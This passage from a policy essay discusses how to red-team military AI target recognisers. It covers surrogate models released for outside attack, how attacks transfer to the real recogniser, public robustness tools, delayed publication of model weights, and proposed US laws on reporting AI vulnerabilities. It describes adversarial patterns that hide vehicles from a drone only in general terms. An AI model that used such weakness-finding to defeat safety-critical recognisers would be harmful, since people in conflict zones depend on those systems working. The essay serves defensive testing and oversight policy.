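Outsiders can also work on something that resembles the secret system. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, has run three public contests called xView. For the first, in 2018, the unit and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency released satellite pictures with about a million labelled objects of 60 types, including buses, cargo trucks and storage tanks but no armoured vehicles. In the second, competitors graded building damage after disasters, and in the third they searched radar pictures for ships that were not broadcasting their positions.

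The contests produced software that people used. After the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, for example, relief teams used models from the second contest to find damaged buildings. But the competitors were trying to build the best model, and nobody paid them to break one. Their scores showed which methods work on small objects seen from above, but not how a military recogniser would perform on a painted roof.

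A programme could publish a surrogate, a recogniser of similar design trained on public pictures, and invite people to attack it. The surrogate may not share the real recogniser's weaknesses, because attacks carry over unevenly between models. The programme can measure how serious this problem is by trying attacks that work on the surrogate against the real recogniser, and the reverse, without telling the outsiders anything.

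In an invented example, outsiders submit 200 patterns that fool the surrogate. Cleared staff test all 200 on the real recogniser, and 60 work. The staff then test the surrogate with 50 patterns already known to fool the real recogniser, and only 10 work. The contest was worth holding because it produced 60 working attacks, but the second test means that outsiders who study the surrogate would probably miss most of the real recogniser's weaknesses. Staff who ran only the first test might think the contest had covered nearly everything.

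An enemy can also download the surrogate. With these numbers, a pattern that fools the surrogate has a 30% chance of fooling the real recogniser. If the enemy could already reach 20% with its own model, the surrogate has raised the enemy's chances by half. But the programme learns which 60 of the 200 patterns fool the real recogniser, while the enemy has to find out in the field.

A more realistic surrogate helps both the programme and the enemy. If the real recogniser started from a public backbone, a surrogate built on the same backbone would share more of the recogniser's weaknesses, but the enemy would also learn from it which backbone to study. A programme could publish surrogates built on several backbones, including the real one, without saying which one the recogniser uses.

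### The call for an academic hackathon

The US government already favours having academics test AI. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House asked the Defense Department and several civilian agencies to coordinate a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security vulnerabilities, among other things. The plan did not call for weapons to be among these systems or specify what access the academics should get.

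No hackathon on a military AI system is known to have followed, but other parts of the plan have moved forward. The plan asked DARPA to lead work on AI robustness, which is one of the subjects of the agency's AI Forge roadmap. NIST has been looking at new guidance on responding to AI incidents, as the plan required, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). A surrogate recogniser would be a suitable target for a hackathon, since foreign graduate students at American universities could attack it without clearances.

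### Public tools, secret results

Insiders can also use outsiders' methods. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for free tools for testing image recognisers through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability programme. One of them, Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit, alters pictures to look as if a particular camera took them. The user enters details such as the focal length and flying height, and the software calculates how blurred or noisy the picture would be.

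Someone on a classified network could enter the drone's real sensor settings into the tool, run the recogniser on the altered pictures and keep the results secret. Thousands of people can look for mistakes in the tool without learning which camera the drone carries.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a similar division of labour. The Pentagon would require companies to take part in standard tests before it bought their models, and would have its own red team attack the models. That team would know about classified threats and unusual military situations that outside vendors are unlikely to reproduce fully.

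Information leaks outward mainly through carelessness, for example if an engineer posts a question that mentions an unusual sensor setting. A less obvious danger is that the tool itself may have been tampered with. In early 2024 someone who had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, added a back door to it. A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, caught it after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. A sealed network would stop an intruder from using such a back door remotely, but a tampered testing tool could still give a weak recogniser a good score.

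The enemy can read the public tests too, and might avoid the blur and noise that the toolkit imitates and try something it leaves out, such as a decoy. Public tools are most useful as a starting point. As the broken AI defences showed, running a fixed list of known attacks can make a weak defence look almost perfect.

### Delayed release

Governments often declassify a design after they have stopped using it, but they may wait too long for testers to help. The United States launched its last Hexagon spy satellite in 1986 and declassified the programme in 2011. By then there were no satellites left to repair, though historians learned a lot about them.

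The NSA declassified the Skipjack cipher much sooner, in 1998, while the Defense Department was still using it in Fortezza cards, which encrypted messages on personal computers. The department wanted companies to make cheaper products that worked with the cards. Outsiders then found that the cipher had a thin security margin, while some users could still act on the finding.

Developers who retrain a recogniser every month replace versions much faster than the Navy retires submarines. The programme could publish each version two years after replacing it, and cleared staff could test outsiders' attacks on the current version. Publishing old versions could still expose the current one, because new versions may inherit old weaknesses, as the research on AI driving models suggested.

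If each yearly update removed 30% of the weaknesses that remained from the original version, 49% would survive after two years and 17% after five. The 30% is invented, but a programme could measure its own figure by trying old attacks on new versions. If the original version were published after two years, outsiders would find many weaknesses that still matter, and so would the enemy. Waiting five years would make publication safer but much less useful.

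A fixed delay also doesn't depend on what the enemy already has. An enemy that has captured a hundred drones may have read the weights of the version they carried, and keeping that version from friendly researchers may then protect very little. The programme could decide when to publish a version based on such losses instead of its age, but it would still have to consider enemies that have captured nothing.

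### Protected reports from insiders

A recogniser's operators and engineers are the people most likely to notice that it fails at dusk. They need somewhere to report the problem and some assurance that doing so won't end their careers, but they don't need access to the design.

Aviation has a working model for an arrangement between secrecy and publication. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report dangerous mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names and puts many of the reports in a public database. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports.

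In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed something similar for military AI, explicitly basing it on safety reporting and vulnerability disclosure programmes. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create one department-wide programme to collect, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include near misses, in which a system might foreseeably have caused serious harm but did not. Vulnerabilities would include any exploitable weakness that could materially affect a mission, so a pattern that hides tanks from a drone should qualify.

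Members of the armed forces, civilian employees, and contractors and subcontractors at any level could use the protected process. A professor who found a weakness by attacking a surrogate model could use the process only if she worked under a Pentagon contract.

The protection is also limited. The department could not retaliate against someone who reports in good faith "on the basis of that report alone", but officials could still cite another reason. Wiley's lawyers warn that this may protect contractors less than they hope. The protection also seems to cover only the department's actions, so it might not have helped Nira Schwartz, the engineer who questioned the missile-defence software, because her employer fired her. A separate law already protects contractors' employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, but an unintended weakness in a neural network may not count as either.

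Under Section 1501, an official would sort the reports by whether they need a response from the whole department, one programme or a local unit. For flaws that affect the whole department, the official would have to require a written plan and check that any measures in it were in place before people went on using the system. That would address the problem of the weapon with 19 known flaws left unfixed. But a weakness in one drone's recogniser would probably count as a programme matter, and the Secretary of Defense could then choose whatever response seemed appropriate.

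The public would learn a little, because the department would give Congress an unclassified account every year from 2027 to 2031 of the number of reports, the main trends and the corrections. Officials could put details in a classified annex.

Wiley's lawyers also think contractors might become more reluctant to show the government unfinished models, since almost any problem with them could lead to a report. That would be a loss, because problems are cheapest to fix in a prototype. Congress could reduce the risk by exempting prototypes that no unit is using yet, but then it would learn of some design errors later.

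The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026. The full House passed its version of the defence act in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). As of mid-October, only a committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said the act was ready to pass if it could be combined with other legislation. The text of a combined package might come out that weekend (Rosenberg and Rainey 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Negotiators may have changed or dropped the reporting programme since the May draft.

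### Reports from large AI companies

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in October 2026. It would require companies to report problems, whereas Section 1501 would protect individuals who come forward. Vincent reported that the Act would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour after discovering that it was material. They would also have to tell the Pentagon who can access the weights, and confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

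The $100 million threshold fits the companies behind large chatbots, four of which signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025. A small firm that sells a target recogniser for $5 million would not have to report under this bill, even if its product determined which vehicles a drone attacked. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December.

In June, Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which went to the Armed Services Committee. It has the same two deadlines, and its reporting section also mainly covers general-purpose models. But another section would cover a recogniser that supports lethal targeting. Before the military first used that category of AI in operations, a senior official would have to confirm that it had been tested in realistic conditions, including under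 attack "where feasible", and that its known limitations had been recorded. Congress would normally receive a summary of the tests 15 days in advance.

### Lists of flaws as a target for spies

Anyone who steals a collection of reported flaws gets the results of everybody's testing at once. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had used a stolen password to read restricted entries in its list of bugs, including 53 severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla believed the intruder had used one of them to attack Firefox users.

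But 43 of the 53 had already been fixed in the released browser when the intruder learned of them, so fast repairs had made most of the stolen list worthless. A list of the flaws in the weapon from GAO's report would have been much more useful to a thief, since 19 of the 20 still worked. A central list of flaws is therefore much more dangerous in an organisation that repairs them slowly, as the Pentagon often does.

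Each additional copy of a report also raises the risk of a leak. Under Gillibrand's June bill, a company would send its report to one under secretary, and the Secretary of Defense would have to pass it to at least six other offices, including the NSA's AI security centre and Cyber Command. Two committees of Congress would get a notice that includes the suspected method of attack. If each of these nine recipients had a 1% chance of losing the information in a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one leak would be about 9% a year and 36% over five years. The bill would require procedures to protect the reports but leaves their design to the Secretary.

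The Federation of American Scientists also recommends a central repository for test results and lessons from many AI systems. It argues that comparing them would help officials find weaknesses that appear only when models work together. A spy with access to the repository could make the same comparison to choose which system to attack.

For software flaws, the central office may need to record only which component is faulty and who to ask about it. Five drone programmes using the same video decoder could then warn one another, while only the programme that found the flaw held the working attack. This is harder for a model weakness, because an enemy who read even a summary, such as "misses tanks under wet netting", would know what to do.
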